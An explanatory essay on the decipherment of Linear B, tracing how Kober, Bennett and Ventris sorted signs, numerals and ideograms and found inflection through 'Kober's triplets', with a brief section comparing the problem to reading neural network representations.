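# How Linear B was deciphered without a bilingual text, and whether neural networks can be read the same way

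## The tablets and the problem they posed

Linear B is a Bronze Age script that palace clerks on Crete and the Greek mainland scratched into clay between roughly 1400 and 1200 BC to keep their accounts. It went out of use when the palaces burned. In 1952 an English architect, Michael Ventris, worked out how to read it, and the language proved to be an early form of Greek. He had not known the language in advance, and he had no bilingual, a text written in both the unread script and one that scholars could already read, as the Rosetta Stone was for Egyptian. Neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI systems, pose a similar problem because they encode whatever they process as long lists of numbers for which nobody has a key. This raises the questions of what made the tablets readable and whether neural networks offer investigators anything comparable.

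### The people and the dates

Five people did most of the work on Linear B. Sir Arthur Evans, who ran the Ashmolean Museum in Oxford, dug up the tablets at Knossos in Crete, named the script and controlled access to it until he died. Alice Kober, who taught classics at Brooklyn College in New York, showed from the texts alone that words changed their endings according to their grammatical role. Emmett Bennett, an American who had worked on coded Japanese messages during the Second World War, sorted out which signs the script contained and edited the tablets from Pylos on the mainland. Ventris, who never went to university and worked on the script largely in his spare time, worked out which sounds the signs stood for. John Chadwick, a Cambridge classicist who had also broken codes in the war, heard Ventris announce the result on the radio and began working with him.

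Chadwick (1958) told the story for general readers in *The Decipherment of Linear B*. Palaima (2017), in *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G.F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis, Decipherment*, objects that the book makes success look inevitable. Chadwick was writing while classicists were attacking the decipherment, and he presented Ventris's method as sound from the start, but by Palaima's account Ventris kept forcing Etruscan values onto the texts until the final months. The objection concerns how Ventris worked and has little bearing on what Chadwick reports about the tablets themselves.

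The main dates come from Chadwick, from the University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* and from Nash, in *Cracking the Code of Linear B*:

- **1878:** Minos Kalokairinos, a Greek businessman, digs at Knossos and probably turns up the first tablet.
- **1900:** Evans starts his own dig there and finds tablets within about a week.
- **1939:** Carl Blegen, an American archaeologist, finds some 600 more at Pylos.
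- **1941:** Evans dies with most of the Knossos tablets unpublished.
- **1943–1950:** Kober publishes her articles on the script. She dies in May 1950, aged 43.
- **1951:** In January Ventris writes the first of his twenty Work Notes, papers that he circulated to other scholars. Bennett publishes the Pylos tablets the same year.
- **1952:** The Knossos tablets appear in print. On 1 June Ventris asks in the last Work Note whether the texts are in Greek, and on 1 July he tells BBC listeners that they are.
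- **1953:** Newly found tablets from Pylos support the reading.
- **1956:** Ventris dies in a road accident, aged 34, shortly before his joint book with Chadwick comes out.

### Clay from Knossos and Pylos

Evans went to Crete looking for writing. He had seen the treasure that Heinrich Schliemann dug from the graves at Mycenae, on the mainland, and he reasoned that a kingdom with no mines could have supported so many specialised craftsmen only through an organised economy, which would have needed book-keeping. Engraved seal-stones in the antique shops of Athens led him to the island. At Knossos he found three scripts. The oldest used small pictures, and he named it hieroglyphic. The other two had simpler signs drawn in outline, and he named them Linear A and Linear B. Almost all the Knossos tablets are in Linear B, the only one of the three that anyone has deciphered.

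The tablets are flat lumps of clay, mostly dull grey, ranging from labels little more than an inch across to pages ten inches by five. The clerks dried them but never fired them, and could pound up outdated records in water and reuse the clay. The tablets survive because the palace burned down and the heat baked them. Evans once left a newly excavated batch in a storeroom overnight, and rain came through the roof and turned it to mud.

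Kober (1948), in *The Minoan Scripts*, counted about 1,800 inscriptions from Knossos. Nash gives more than 4,000 tablets, many of them fragments, and much of the difference probably comes from how the broken pieces are counted. Kober thought 1,800 records could be only a small fraction of what so large a palace had produced, because the handwriting was too fluent for clerks who wrote so little. She suspected that they had kept most of their records on something perishable, perhaps palm leaves. Nearly all the surviving texts are lists and accounts.

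Blegen was looking for the palace of Nestor, the old king in Homer, when his first trial trench at Pylos ran through an archive room. The tablets there were in the same script as those at Knossos but were some two centuries later. This was hard to reconcile with Evans's view that the Minoans, a non-Greek people, had ruled Greece from Crete. His followers proposed that the tablets were loot from Crete, or that raiders had captured Cretan scribes and brought them back to work for them. Hardly anyone considered that the Knossos tablets might be in Greek too.

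### Why so little was in print

By custom, archaeologists have the right to publish their finds first, and Evans kept that right without fully using it. He had the Clarendon Press cast a special typeface, and in 1909 he published a first volume, on the hieroglyphic script. The First World War followed, and after it he wrote his long history of the palace. According to Chadwick, 120 Linear B tablets were in print by 1935. The Finnish scholar Johannes Sundwall got into the museum on Crete, copied thirty-eight more and published them, which severely displeased Evans.

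After Evans died the job passed to his old friend Sir John Myres, who was by then too frail to travel. The tablets were in a museum at Iraklion that did not reopen until 1950, so he relied on drawings made for Evans, some of them inaccurate. Blegen's team, however, had photographed the Pylos tablets before the war reached Greece, and Blegen gave the photographs to his student Bennett to edit. The Bank of Athens kept the tablets themselves in its vaults through the occupation.

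Kober reported in 1948 that just over 200 of the 1,800 Knossos inscriptions were in print, mostly as hand copies, along with photographs of seven Pylos tablets. An outsider could see less than a tenth of the known texts. Scholars had no agreed list of signs and no published list of words, and each worked from a private version of both. Both copies and photographs could mislead, and Kober admitted misreading a word from a photograph. A few insiders had access to more texts. According to Palaima, Kober and Bennett exchanged her 1,800 texts from Knossos for his 636 from Pylos between 1947 and 1950.

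How much harm the delay did is debatable. Nash says it undoubtedly held the decipherment back. Chadwick thought the chances of success had been very small in any case, but that early publication would have spared scholars much of the fifty years of useless speculation. Both views have some support. Kober's articles established a good deal from the few texts in print, and Ventris solved the problem only after the Pylos texts came out.

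### Three kinds of writing

Chadwick distinguishes three basic ways of writing a language, which need very different numbers of signs. The first uses a sign for each word, as Chinese largely does. A literate reader must then know several thousand signs, and the big dictionaries list as many as 50,000. The second, a syllabary, uses a sign for each syllable, so a word such as *individual* is written with five signs, in-di-vi-du-al. Syllabaries suit languages whose syllables mostly end in a vowel, and Japanese is written with a syllabary of only 48 signs. A syllabary would suit English badly, because a word like *strength* is one syllable and would need a sign almost to itself. The third, an alphabet, uses a sign for each single sound. English has 26 letters and Russian has 32.

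Linear B spells words with just under ninety signs. Chadwick counted 89 and Cambridge gives 87, since a few rare shapes may be variants of others. That is far too few for a script with one sign per word and far too many for an alphabet, which leaves a syllabary. Evans had reached the same conclusion in 1901 from the small number of signs between the upright strokes that separate words.

The count is good evidence for a syllabary, but Kober called the syllabary an assumption that she could not then prove and that might be entirely wrong. She adopted it because it was simple and fitted the few known facts. Others ignored the count. In 1931, for example, F. G. Gordon published a reading that treated each sign as a whole word.

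### Known and unknown

An unread text can be unread for different reasons, and Chadwick sorts the possibilities into three cases.

In one, an unknown script records a known language. Old Persian was like this when the German scholar Georg Grotefend began to decipher its wedge-shaped signs in 1802. Once he recognised the names of people in the texts, the language was largely intelligible through its relative Avestan, which scholars could already read. A decipherer in this position can check a guess, because a correct one produces words that he or others know.

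In another, the script is known and the language is not. Etruscan, from ancient Italy, is written in a form of the Greek alphabet, so anyone can sound it out. But it has no relative close enough to explain the words, and the thousands of funerary inscriptions repeat the same phrases, so much of it remains obscure.

In the remaining case, both the script and the language are unknown, and Linear B seemed to belong here. Guesses are then impossible to check. If someone assigns the sound *ka* to a sign, the resulting words belong to a language nobody knows, so they look equally plausible whether *ka* is right or wrong. In one published attempt, Gordon supposed that the language was close to Basque and read palace inventories as elegiac poems, in one instance by turning the tablet upside down. Experts made mistakes too. Bedřich Hrozný had earned his reputation by showing that Hittite, an ancient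 language of Anatolia, was Indo-European, yet in 1949 he took a Pylos tablet to record a tribute in saffron. It actually concerns leases and a quantity of wheat.

A bilingual text helps decipher an unknown script because the readable half shows what the unreadable half should contain. The Rosetta Stone let scholars match the royal names in its Greek text with those in its Egyptian text and work out the sounds of Egyptian signs from them. Most scholars therefore thought it hopeless to decipher an unknown script in an unknown language without a bilingual text.

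Kober thought that they were being optimistic. She wrote that the script, the language and the meaning were all unknown. A bilingual would supply only the meaning, and even with the Rosetta Stone, found in 1799, Jean-François Champollion did not publish convincing proof of his decipherment until 1824. In her view nobody could decipher an unknown language in an unknown script, "bilingual or no bilingual", without first eliminating one of the unknowns. She proposed to do that by studying how words changed their endings, hoping the pattern would reveal either the family of the language or something about the sounds of the signs.

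Such a study needs a lot of text. The Phaistos Disk, a clay disk from Crete, carries only 241 stamped signs, 45 of them different, and no one has found anything else quite like it. Palaima quotes the archaeologist Elizabeth Barber's verdict that this is too little for anyone to prove a decipherment or for anyone else to refute one. Linear B had enough text, at least for those who had access to it.

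Chadwick compared decipherment to code-breaking, where an analyst with enough messages indexes them until regularities appear. The comparison is imperfect, since a code-breaker normally knows the underlying language. But Chadwick took it further, writing that one could imagine someone coming to understand texts in an unknown language without finding the sound of a single sign.

### A cousin that scholars could read

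One possible source of sound values was a syllabary that people on Cyprus used to write Greek from at least the sixth century BC until the third or second. It looked related to the Cretan scripts. George Smith took the first steps towards reading it in the 1870s, using bilingual texts that paired it with Phoenician or the Greek alphabet. Each of its 54 signs stands for a vowel or a consonant plus a vowel.

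Such a script is poorly suited to Greek. The Cypriot signs do not distinguish *k* from *g* or *kh*, and they cannot show a consonant without a vowel after it. Writers therefore added silent vowels and left out some consonants. The Greek *anthropos*, "man", becomes *a-to-ro-po-se*. The *n* is omitted, an extra *o* separates *th* from *r*, and a silent *e* follows the final *s*.

Nearly everyone who tackled Linear B began by giving its signs the sounds of similar-looking Cypriot signs. Chadwick counts seven easy matches, and the rest were guesses. Of the 32 matches in Myres's table, only 11 were right or nearly right. Kober had already explained why the method was weak. Scholars were comparing at least 120 Cypriot signs, including local variants, with more than 300 signs from all the Minoan scripts combined, and 15 true matches was a generous estimate.

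The comparison also suggested that the tablets were not in Greek. Many Greek words end in *s*, so many words in Cypriot spelling end in the sign *se*. Linear B has a sign that is recognisably the same, but it rarely ends a word. The argument would have been fair if the two scripts had shared their spelling rules. They did not, but nobody could have known that before the decipherment.

### What a neural network's representation is

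A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a training process has adjusted, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. The network turns an input, such as the word *horse* in a sentence, into a list of numbers, and each successive layer computes new lists from earlier ones. The list at any given point, called a vector, is the network's representation of the input there, and in a large language model it can contain thousands of numbers. Researchers with access to the network can print out every number, but training doesn't label what any of them stands for. People still speak of reading a representation because similar inputs tend to produce similar lists, and because the network computes its output from these lists, so they must contain, in some form, whatever it uses about the input. Reading them means finding out which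 patterns in the numbers go with which properties of the input, for instance that a noun is plural or that a word names an animal.

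## Sorting signs, words, numbers and pictures

Someone who cannot read a script can still sort its signs. To sort Linear B, scholars decided which marks on the clay were the same sign, then separated the signs that spelt words from the numerals, measures and pictures of goods. They could do nearly all of this without guessing a sound or assuming a language, and every later step depended on it.

### Which shapes are the same sign

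A reader of English recognises a letter in different people's handwriting because she knows which letters are possible and what words they spell. Chadwick points out that a decipherer knows neither. Two similar shapes might be the same sign written by two people, like a 7 with and without a bar, or two different signs, like O and Q.

The clerks' habits made the decision harder. Bennett (1966), in *Some Local Differences in the Linear B Script*, compared the writing of a clerk at Knossos, who left more than 500 tablets, with that of a clerk at Pylos. The Knossos clerk usually wrote the most important word on a tablet larger than the rest, and he often gave those larger signs extra strokes. Sign 04 normally has three pairs of horizontal strokes, but he freely left out a pair, and one of his examples has five strokes, apparently because he was in a hurry. (Scholars cite the signs by two-digit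 numbers, which follow Bennett's own grouping of similar shapes.)

Elsewhere a small difference separates two signs. The Knossos clerk drew signs 81 and 82 with the same curved wings and distinguished them only by smaller details, whereas the Pylos clerk gave 81 a simpler pair of wings. The shape of the wings therefore helps distinguish the two signs in the Pylos clerk's writing but not in the Knossos clerk's. Bennett concluded that nobody today can tell by instinct which strokes are essential, and that only the clerks' own practice can show it.

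One way to test whether two similar shapes are different signs is to look for both on the same tablet, since a clerk would probably not change how he drew a sign halfway through. Myres relied on this test in *Scripta Minoa II*, the volume of Knossos tablets he completed from Evans's papers. Its section on the signs, *The Minoan Linear Signary*, separates two look-alikes because they occur together in one text. But the test can fail, because Bennett's clerk sometimes wrote a sign in both its simple and elaborate forms on one tablet. Two shapes may also be the same sign if they replace each other in words that otherwise match, but clerks occasionally spelt the same word in two ways, using signs that really were different. No single test was enough, so Bennett had to compare a great many examples.

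He did this first in his doctoral thesis of 1947 on the Pylos tablets. Judson, in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, calls his list of signs a crucial first step in any successful decipherment. The thesis was never published and Ventris never saw it, but the two men were exchanging ideas by letter, and Chadwick thinks Ventris's suggestions must have improved the result. Other scholars got a reliable list only with Bennett's book *The Pylos Tablets* in 1951.

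Until then, counts of the signs were unreliable. Suppose sign A occurs 100 times, 80 of them at the start of a word, and a similar sign B also occurs 100 times, but only five of them at the start. An investigator who takes A and B for one sign will record 200 occurrences, 85 of them at the start, and will miss that A usually begins a word, the sort of clue that later led Ventris to the vowels. Splitting one sign into two is as harmful, because a common sign then looks like two rare ones, and a word that two clerks wrote slightly differently looks like two words. Ventris, Bennett and the Greek scholar Konstantinos Ktistopoulos all compiled their frequency tables after the Pylos list existed.

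*Scripta Minoa II* shows the errors that arose without such a list. It came out a year after Bennett's book, but Myres had prepared it from Evans's drawings, and by Chadwick's account he sometimes confused different signs and sometimes treated variants of one sign as separate signs. He knew the danger, and in *The Minoan Linear Signary* he criticised Hrozný for merging signs that are distinct on the tablets and even occur in the same texts. Evans's printing type had the opposite fault, with many characters that were only meaningless variants of others.

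Bennett's list was not final either. Signs 18 and 19 occur only a few times, and in 1958 Chadwick still could not tell whether they were variants of sign 17. In 1966 Bennett left out some marks because he doubted that they were syllabic signs. Both men had too few examples, and no method of comparison can make up for that. Nearly a sixth of the signs still have no certain sound, and Judson says that in many cases this is also because there are too few examples.

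### Signs inside words and signs before numbers

Most of the writing on a tablet is in runs of two to eight signs, separated by upright strokes. Scholars call each run a sign-group and take it to be a word. Other signs stand alone before a number, and many of these are recognisable pictures, such as a horse, a wheel or a three-legged pot. These lone signs, called ideograms, probably represent the things the clerk was counting, and scholars write their meanings in capitals, as in HORSE 2. The signs inside the groups are syllabic signs, which spell words.

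The rule sorts uses of signs better than it sorts the signs themselves, because some signs have both uses. Clerks used several syllabic signs as abbreviations for goods or measures, much as an English shopkeeper might write *p* for pence. In *Linear B-abel*, his index of the ideograms, Bennett lists signs 21, 22, 23 and 85 as syllabic signs that also stood for sheep, goats, cattle and pigs. He adds that the clerks often drew them a little differently when they meant the animal. *The Minoan Linear Signary* also records a few cases, found by Myres, of a commodity sign inside a word, perhaps to spell an unusual syllable. On some tablets the mark between two words looks much like the numeral 1, so an editor had to decide which one the clerk meant.

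Setting aside the ideograms leaves 87 to 89 signs, which points to a syllabary. The Cypriot script distinguishes five vowels and twelve consonants and has signs only for open syllables, which end in a vowel, so it needs at most 65. A script with the same sounds that also had signs for closed syllables, such as *pat* and *tok*, could need another 720. Fewer than ninety signs therefore suggest a simple syllabary of open syllables, like the Cypriot and Japanese ones, and make a system as complicated as Babylonian cuneiform unlikely.

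This argument depends on the two sorting steps and hardly at all on the exact total. If an investigator had counted the ideograms along with the syllabic signs, or counted every variant as a separate sign, the total would have run into the hundreds and suggested a mixed script like cuneiform.

### Numbers and measures

The numerals were the easiest part of the script, and Evans tabulated them early. The system is decimal, but it has no zero and the position of a mark doesn't change its value. The clerk repeated each mark as often as he needed it, as in Roman numerals:

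| Mark | Value | Number of marks in 12,345 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle with rays and a central bar | 10,000 | 1 |
| Circle with rays | 1,000 | 2 |
| Plain circle | 100 | 3 |
| Horizontal stroke | 10 | 4 |
| Vertical stroke | 1 | 5 |

Arithmetic can test these values without knowledge of the language. Some tablets list several entries and end with a total, and Myres noted in *Linear Script B*, another part of *Scripta Minoa II*, that the total sometimes equals the sum of the entries. If a circle had meant 60 or 1,000, those totals would not match.

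The signs for measuring goods by weight or volume took longer to explain. Bennett explained them in 1950, in his first published article, which the University of Texas at Austin's *Bennett Offprint Finding Aid* (2017) describes as still authoritative. He showed that one set of signs recorded weights and two sets recorded volumes, and he correctly guessed that one of the volume sets was for dry goods and the other for liquids. These two sets had different signs for a larger unit but shared the signs for the smaller ones. Chadwick compares this to English, in which pints and quarts measure both dry goods and liquids, but bushels measure only dry goods and gallons only liquids.

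A reader can work out how many small units make a large one without understanding the words. In old British accounts, for example, the shillings column never goes above nineteen because twenty shillings made a pound, so anyone who looked through enough accounts could discover the ratio. Sums that carry from one unit to the next confirm it.

Bennett's work also revealed a difference between Linear B and the older, related script Linear A. Linear A clerks had special signs for fractions, whereas Linear B clerks wrote part of a unit as a number of smaller units, as people do with pounds and ounces. Evans had thought that the two scripts recorded the same language, and Chadwick treats Bennett's result as in effect an attack on that view. The result is weak evidence about language, since people can change their measures without changing their language, but it did show that scholars could not safely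 assume that what held for one script held for the other.

### Sorting the pictures and the tablets

Some ideograms were easy to recognise, including MAN, WOMAN, HORSE, PIG, SWORD, CHARIOT and WHEEL. Others had become too stylised, and scholars had to infer their meaning from the signs that appeared with them. For example, three of these signs regularly appeared on the same tablets as HORSE and PIG, so they probably stood for livestock too, although it was hard to tell which meant sheep, which goats and which cattle.

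The animal signs also came in two modified forms, one with two short bars across the main upright and the other with the upright split into a fork. Evans guessed correctly that the bars marked males and the fork marked females. Sundwall agreed that the forms marked sex but had them the wrong way round. The pictures alone could not show which was right, and Kober settled the matter from the two forms of the word for "total".

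Scholars sometimes disagreed even about the general subject of a sign. One sign occurs both in words and before numbers, often near livestock. According to *The Minoan Linear Signary*, Evans thought it looked like a pair of shears and suggested it meant wool. Sundwall first took it for an ox's head and later for a pair of scales, and Myres himself thought it was a fodder crop. All of them knew where the sign occurred, but they disagreed about what it looked like. The decipherment did not end such doubts. A decade later, in *Linear B-abel*, Bennett allowed that ideograms 124 and 125 might be one sign that editors had split by mistake.

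Despite these uncertainties, Bennett could use the ideograms to group the Pylos tablets by subject. He gave each class a prefix of letters, which scholars still use to cite the tablets. Tablets with the prefix Aa, for example, list women, and at Knossos the D series deals with sheep and Sc 230 is a chariot tablet. After the decipherment, Chadwick found the classification remarkably accurate. It let a decipherer compare similar tablets and see which words changed and which stayed the same.

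### What a word's place on the tablet reveals

A list has a fixed layout, so a word's position on it limits what the word can mean. Chadwick sets out the main patterns:

| What stands on the tablet | Probable kind of word |
|---|---|
| A different word on each line, each with MAN 1 | A man's name |
| One word with MAN and a larger number, on several tablets | An occupation or a description, such as "tailors" or "men of Phaistos" |
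| One word that regularly accompanies one ideogram | The name of the goods |
| Several different words that accompany the same ideogram | Descriptions of different types |
| A word before a number that is the sum of those above it | "Total" |

The first two patterns work because of what clerks need to record. A muster roll gives each man one line, but a clerk recording rations for forty tailors has no reason to name them all. Names from muster rolls also appear on tablets about goods, and Myres inferred that these were the people who gave or received the goods.

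Two more words came from lists of women. In these lists, WOMEN and a number were often followed by two words, each with its own number. In 1927 A. E. Cowley, taking up a suggestion by Evans, argued that these words meant "boys" and "girls". His argument was sound, but nothing in the lists showed whether 70-42 or 70-54 meant "boys", and he and Evans both chose wrongly.

This study of the same words in different combinations is known as the combinatory method. Its weak point was the step from a word's position to a definite meaning. Myres concluded that most sign-groups on the goods tablets were names of people or places, because there were so many of them and most occurred only rarely. He preferred people, whereas Hrozný preferred places. Myres replied that there might be place names but that somebody would have to prove it, and he cited the precedent of Champollion, who had assumed that the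 groups inside the oval frames of Egyptian inscriptions were royal names. Champollion's assumption succeeded, but it does not help to choose between people and places on the clay tablets, which turned out to name both.

A classification made this way doesn't depend on the sounds of the signs, so scholars can later use it to test a decipherment. Suppose a scholar classes a word as an occupation by looking only at its position, the numbers and the picture of a man. If someone else then assigns sounds to the signs and the word reads "cow-herds", two independent results agree. If it reads "bronze cauldron", Chadwick would immediately suspect the reading, while allowing that the word might be in the wrong class.

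Some classes of words test a decipherment more strictly than others. Almost any string of syllables could be somebody's name, so a plausible name before MAN 1 proves little. Few strings spell the word for a tripod, so finding that word beside a picture of a tripod, as happened in 1953, is much stronger evidence. A word is a fair test only if the decipherer did not use it to work out the sounds of the signs.

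Sorting words by their place in the lists gave scholars an index and a set of probable meanings. Ventris memorized the signs and whole stretches of text so that he would notice when a group of signs came up again. Exact repetitions were useful, but Chadwick says the most significant finds were often groups that differed only slightly from each other.

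## Finding inflection: Alice Kober's triplets

Two sign-groups that differ only at the end may be one word with two endings. English changes *box* to *boxes*, and Latin changes *dominus*, "master", to *domini* for "of the master" and *domino* for "to the master". Linguists call this inflection, and an investigator can notice it without knowing how any of the signs were pronounced. Alice Kober looked for it in Linear B and published her findings in four papers, in 1945, 1946, 1948 and 1949.

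Similarity between two words proves little by itself. Kober pointed out that *gentian* and *gentile* share several letters, as do *hearse* and *heart*, but neither pair is two forms of one word. A search of several hundred sign-groups for similar beginnings would turn up such coincidences. Kober therefore accepted two sign-groups as forms of one word only if their places on the tablets gave a reason for the change of ending.

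### Endings that recur

Kober's 1945 paper, *Evidence of Inflection in the "Chariot" Tablets from Knossos*, started from the expectation that inflection would leave a pattern in the written words. Wheeler, in *Charting the Unknown*, quotes her as saying that certain signs must appear "over and over again in certain positions." Most tablets are only lists, but Kober looked at the tablets about chariots because she thought they contained complete sentences. In a sentence, a noun may name the owner of something or the person who receives it, and an inflected language changes the noun's form to mark the difference. On the chariot tablets, she found words that occurred in similar contexts with different endings.

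She also thought these tablets might contain verbs, which nobody had yet identified. In 1948 she proposed four candidates. They stood at or near the end of a sentence, where highly inflected languages often put the verb, and they were unusually long. Most Linear B words have three or four signs, and she knew of only 24 words with six signs and 6 with seven. Verbs may be long because they can carry endings for person, number and tense. She called the identification highly likely but not certain.

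In *Inflection in Linear Class B* (1946), Kober examined the nouns. She had noticed that in some lists most of the words ended in one sign, or in one of a few signs, while in other lists different final signs were most common. Some words appeared in both kinds of list with the same beginning but a different last sign (ABCD in one, ABCE in the other), so the lists did not simply contain different words. The same word also appeared on certain long, narrow tablets, always in a particular position, in a form one sign shorter, ABX.

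One such word, in the sign numbers that scholars now use, looks like this:

| Kober's pattern | Signs |
|---|---|
| ABCD | 08-73-30-41-36 |
| ABCE | 08-73-30-41-57 |
| ABX | 08-73-30-12 |

All three forms begin with the signs 08-73-30. The two longer forms continue with 41 and differ only in the last sign, while the short form has 12 in place of 41. Scholars nicknamed these sets "Kober's triplets". Kober took the three forms for grammatical cases of a noun, like *dominus*, *domini* and *domino*, and numbered them I, II and III, with the short form as case III. She wrote that for certain words the change was regular enough to predict, and she was tempted to call the pattern the "First Declension" of Linear B.

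In 1948 Kober printed six sample words with their forms. Two of the patterns covered many words, and the rest were less common. Nearly all the forms had already appeared in print somewhere, so other scholars could have found most of them, but they lacked Kober's index. According to Palaima, she made it while caring for her mother and teaching at Brooklyn College, with five courses in one term and four in the next. Paper was scarce, and she kept her notes on slips filed in old cigarette cartons. The University of Texas at Austin's *AIA Paper 2024, Ciphers, The Grid, Transfer of PASP Archives* (2024) gives the number of slips as more than 200,000. Ancient World Online's *Alice E. Kober Papers Online* (2012) lists about 188,825 items of all kinds in her papers, so the higher figure is probably an estimate.

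For decades nobody could describe exactly how Kober got from the slips to the triplets. Davis and Bronzo (2023), in *Deciphering Kober's Contribution to the Decipherment of Linear B*, worked through her archive to find out. According to the University of Texas at Austin, they established how the slips relate to the notebooks she also kept. Kober analysed the data as she copied it between them, and this was how she found sign-groups in threes. A card index can be used to look up where a given sign or word occurs, but to see that the same three endings keep recurring, she needed related words written out next to each other.

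### Why two signs should share a consonant

Although Kober did not know the sound of any sign, the triplets also contained information about sounds because of how endings that begin with a vowel are written in a syllabary.

Suppose a clerk had to write Latin with signs that each stand for a consonant and a vowel. The stem of *dominus* is *domin-*, and its endings include *-us*, *-i* and *-o*. The clerk has no sign for *n* alone, so he must write it together with the vowel that follows. Leaving out the final *s*, he writes *do-mi-nu*, *do-mi-ni* and *do-mi-no*. The last sign is different each time, and the three signs may look unrelated, but they all stand for syllables that begin with *n*, because the *n* belongs to the stem that the three words share.

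The Linear B word works the same way if its stem ends in a consonant and its endings begin with a vowel. The signs 08-73-30 represent the stem except for its last consonant. In the short form, sign 12 represents that consonant and the vowel of the short ending. In the longer forms, sign 41 represents the same consonant and the first vowel of the longer ending, and 36 or 57 represents the rest. So 12 and 41 should share a consonant but have different vowels, whatever those sounds are.

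The stem could instead be just 08-73-30, with 12, 41-36 and 41-57 as whole endings. In that case 12 and 41 would be unrelated syllables, like *-ness* and *-ful* in English. A single triplet cannot exclude this, but several together make it unlikely, because 12 and 41 would then appear in every word with the same endings. In another type of word, the longer forms have 37 instead of 41 and the short form has 05 instead of 12, while the signs at the very end of the longer forms stay the same. This pattern is expected if each stem has its own final consonant and all the words take the same endings.

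The comparison gives a further result. If the words share their endings, the vowel that begins the longer ending is the same in all of them, so 37 and 41 should have the same vowel. By the same reasoning, 05 and 12 should share the vowel of the short ending. The four signs then fall into a table:

| | Vowel in the longer forms | Vowel in the short form |
|---|---|---|
| Words with one final consonant | 37 | 05 |
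| Words with another | 41 | 12 |

A table like this, with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel, later became known as a grid. It doesn't give the sound of any sign, but it shows which signs share a consonant or a vowel. Learning the sound of sign 41 would therefore reveal the consonant of 12 and the vowel of 37.

### Three assumptions and ten signs

Kober published a table like this in 1948 under the cautious title "Beginning of a tentative phonetic pattern". She stated in a footnote what she had assumed in order to draw it up:

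1. Linear B is a simple syllabary, in which each sign stands for a consonant and a vowel, although some signs may stand for a vowel or a consonant alone.
2. The stem of each word includes the consonant that begins the next-to-last sign of the two longer forms and the last sign of the short form.
3. The words all belong to one declension, so that the vowel after the stem's last consonant is the same for every word in the longer forms, and changes to another vowel, again the same for every word, in the short form.

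The second assumption puts signs in the same row and the third puts them in the same column. Kober left out one of her six sample words because it did not follow the pattern exactly. The other five gave her a table of five consonants by two vowels. In the text she wrote of eight signs, but the table has ten places, and Wheeler counts ten signs in it.

Kober wrote that the table had "no validity", because she could not prove any of the three assumptions. But she added that if someone worked out the inflection more fully, built a reasonably complete table from it, and found that the relationships in it confirmed each other, that agreement might itself prove the assumptions. This test is demanding because a sign that occurs in several kinds of word has to land in the same row and column every time.

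Kober arranged the ten signs in her table without assigning a sound to any of them. Wheeler checked the table against the sounds that scholars now accept and found every sign in the right place. The signs in the first column have the vowel *i*, those in the second have *o*, and the two signs in each row begin with the same consonant.

One of Kober's notebooks has a larger table of twenty signs. The ten published signs are in ink in the upper left corner, four more are in ink, and the last six are in pencil so that she could move them. Wheeler found the placement of the added signs much less accurate. The signs now read as *nu* and *nwa* correctly share a consonant row but are in the *o* column. The plain vowel *u* is in the *w* row. The sign for *we* shares a column with *ta*, and the sign for *te* shares one with *wa* and *ja*, so two columns each mix *e* and *a*.

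Palaima says that Kober had placed about twenty signs correctly by the time she died, but Wheeler's sign-by-sign comparison shows that this number is too high. Some of the errors are near misses. The sounds *w* and *u* are closely related in Greek, and the clerks could spell one goddess's name either *di-u-ja* or *di-wi-ja*. Wheeler suspects that Kober had seen such pairs and concluded that the signs belonged together. Kober did not explain the added signs, so this is a guess, but if it is right, she was already using variant spellings as well as endings, as Ventris later did.

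The evidence for the added signs was weaker. The ten published signs all came from words that changed in the same regular way, with the same two vowels in the same two positions. The added signs involved more vowels, and Kober had no equally regular set of words from which to infer them.

### Endings or particles

The argument depends on the last consonant belonging to the stem, and in some languages it does not. Japanese marks a noun's role with short separate particles that follow it. *Hito*, "person", becomes *hito-ha*, *hito-no* or *hito-wo*, depending on whether the person is the topic, the owner or the object. Written in syllables, these look much like inflected forms because the beginning stays the same and the last sign changes. But *ha*, *no* and *wo* are independent syllables with different consonants, so it would be wrong to put them in one row of a grid because they alternate.

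Chadwick explains how to tell the two apart. *Hito* can stand alone as a word, whereas Latin *domin-* needs an ending to be a word. Japanese nouns also all take the same small set of particles, while Latin nouns fall into groups with different endings. For example, *amicus*, "friend", has the genitive *amici*, but *puella*, "girl", has *puellae*. Several sets of endings in one language therefore suggest true inflection.

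When the Pylos texts came out in 1951, Ventris could compare many more words than Kober had, and he found that nouns formed what he took for the genitive in several ways. Some added the sign 61, as 08-39-32-59 did, and others added 36. Still others replaced their last sign, so that 11-02-10-04-10 became 11-02-10-04-42. If 61 and 36 had been particles like Japanese *no*, every noun should have been able to take either.

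The triplets also suggested that 36 was an inflection rather than a particle. If it had been a particle, the clerk should have added it to the unchanged short form, giving 08-73-30-12-36. He wrote 08-73-30-41-36 instead, so adding the ending had changed the sign before it. But one of Kober's six sample words kept its short form intact, with the pattern ABCD, ABCE, ABC. That pattern fits a particle as well as an inflection, and it gives no evidence about shared consonants.

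Linear B also has endings that are added to a word without changing it, as in 08-73-30-12 and 08-73-30-12-45. Sign 78 appears at the end of many different words, and Ventris concluded that it meant "and", like the Latin suffix *-que*. Treating every final sign as an inflection would have produced false links from 45 and 78. The safe links came from words in which one sign replaced another.

### The two words for "total"

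Besides the triplets, the word for "total" gave Kober evidence of inflection. Its meaning was already known from the sums at the foot of the lists. She had been studying the word since at least 1944, and her 1949 paper, *"Total" in Minoan (Linear Class B)*, was about it.

But the word before the sum was not always the same. In 1948 Kober listed three versions that she thought might be related. The two main ones are 05-12 and 05-31, and the third, 05-12-45, adds the same sign 45 as before. The versions occurred in lists of different things, and she suggested that the word might be changing for gender or number.

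She then compared the versions with the ideograms in the lists. According to Chadwick, she showed that one form of "total" went with MAN and one class of animals, and the other with WOMAN, another class of animals, and swords and similar objects. Because the pictures of men and women were unmistakable, she could tell which form was masculine, and the animals that shared it had to be the males. This settled the old disagreement about which marks on the animal signs meant male and which female.

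The word for "total" took the same form with swords as with women, even though swords have no sex, which proves that the language had grammatical gender. If the two forms had appeared only with males and females, the clerks might simply have been recording sex. French also has grammatical gender, so "all the men" is *tous les hommes* and "all the women" is *toutes les femmes*, but "all the swords" is *toutes les épées* because *épée* is a feminine noun.

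Once scholars could read the signs, Chadwick took 05-31 to be either the feminine or the neuter plural, because the script spells the two alike. The word for the swords may therefore be neuter, in which case 05-31 represents two forms rather than one. This does not weaken the result, since neuter is also a grammatical gender.

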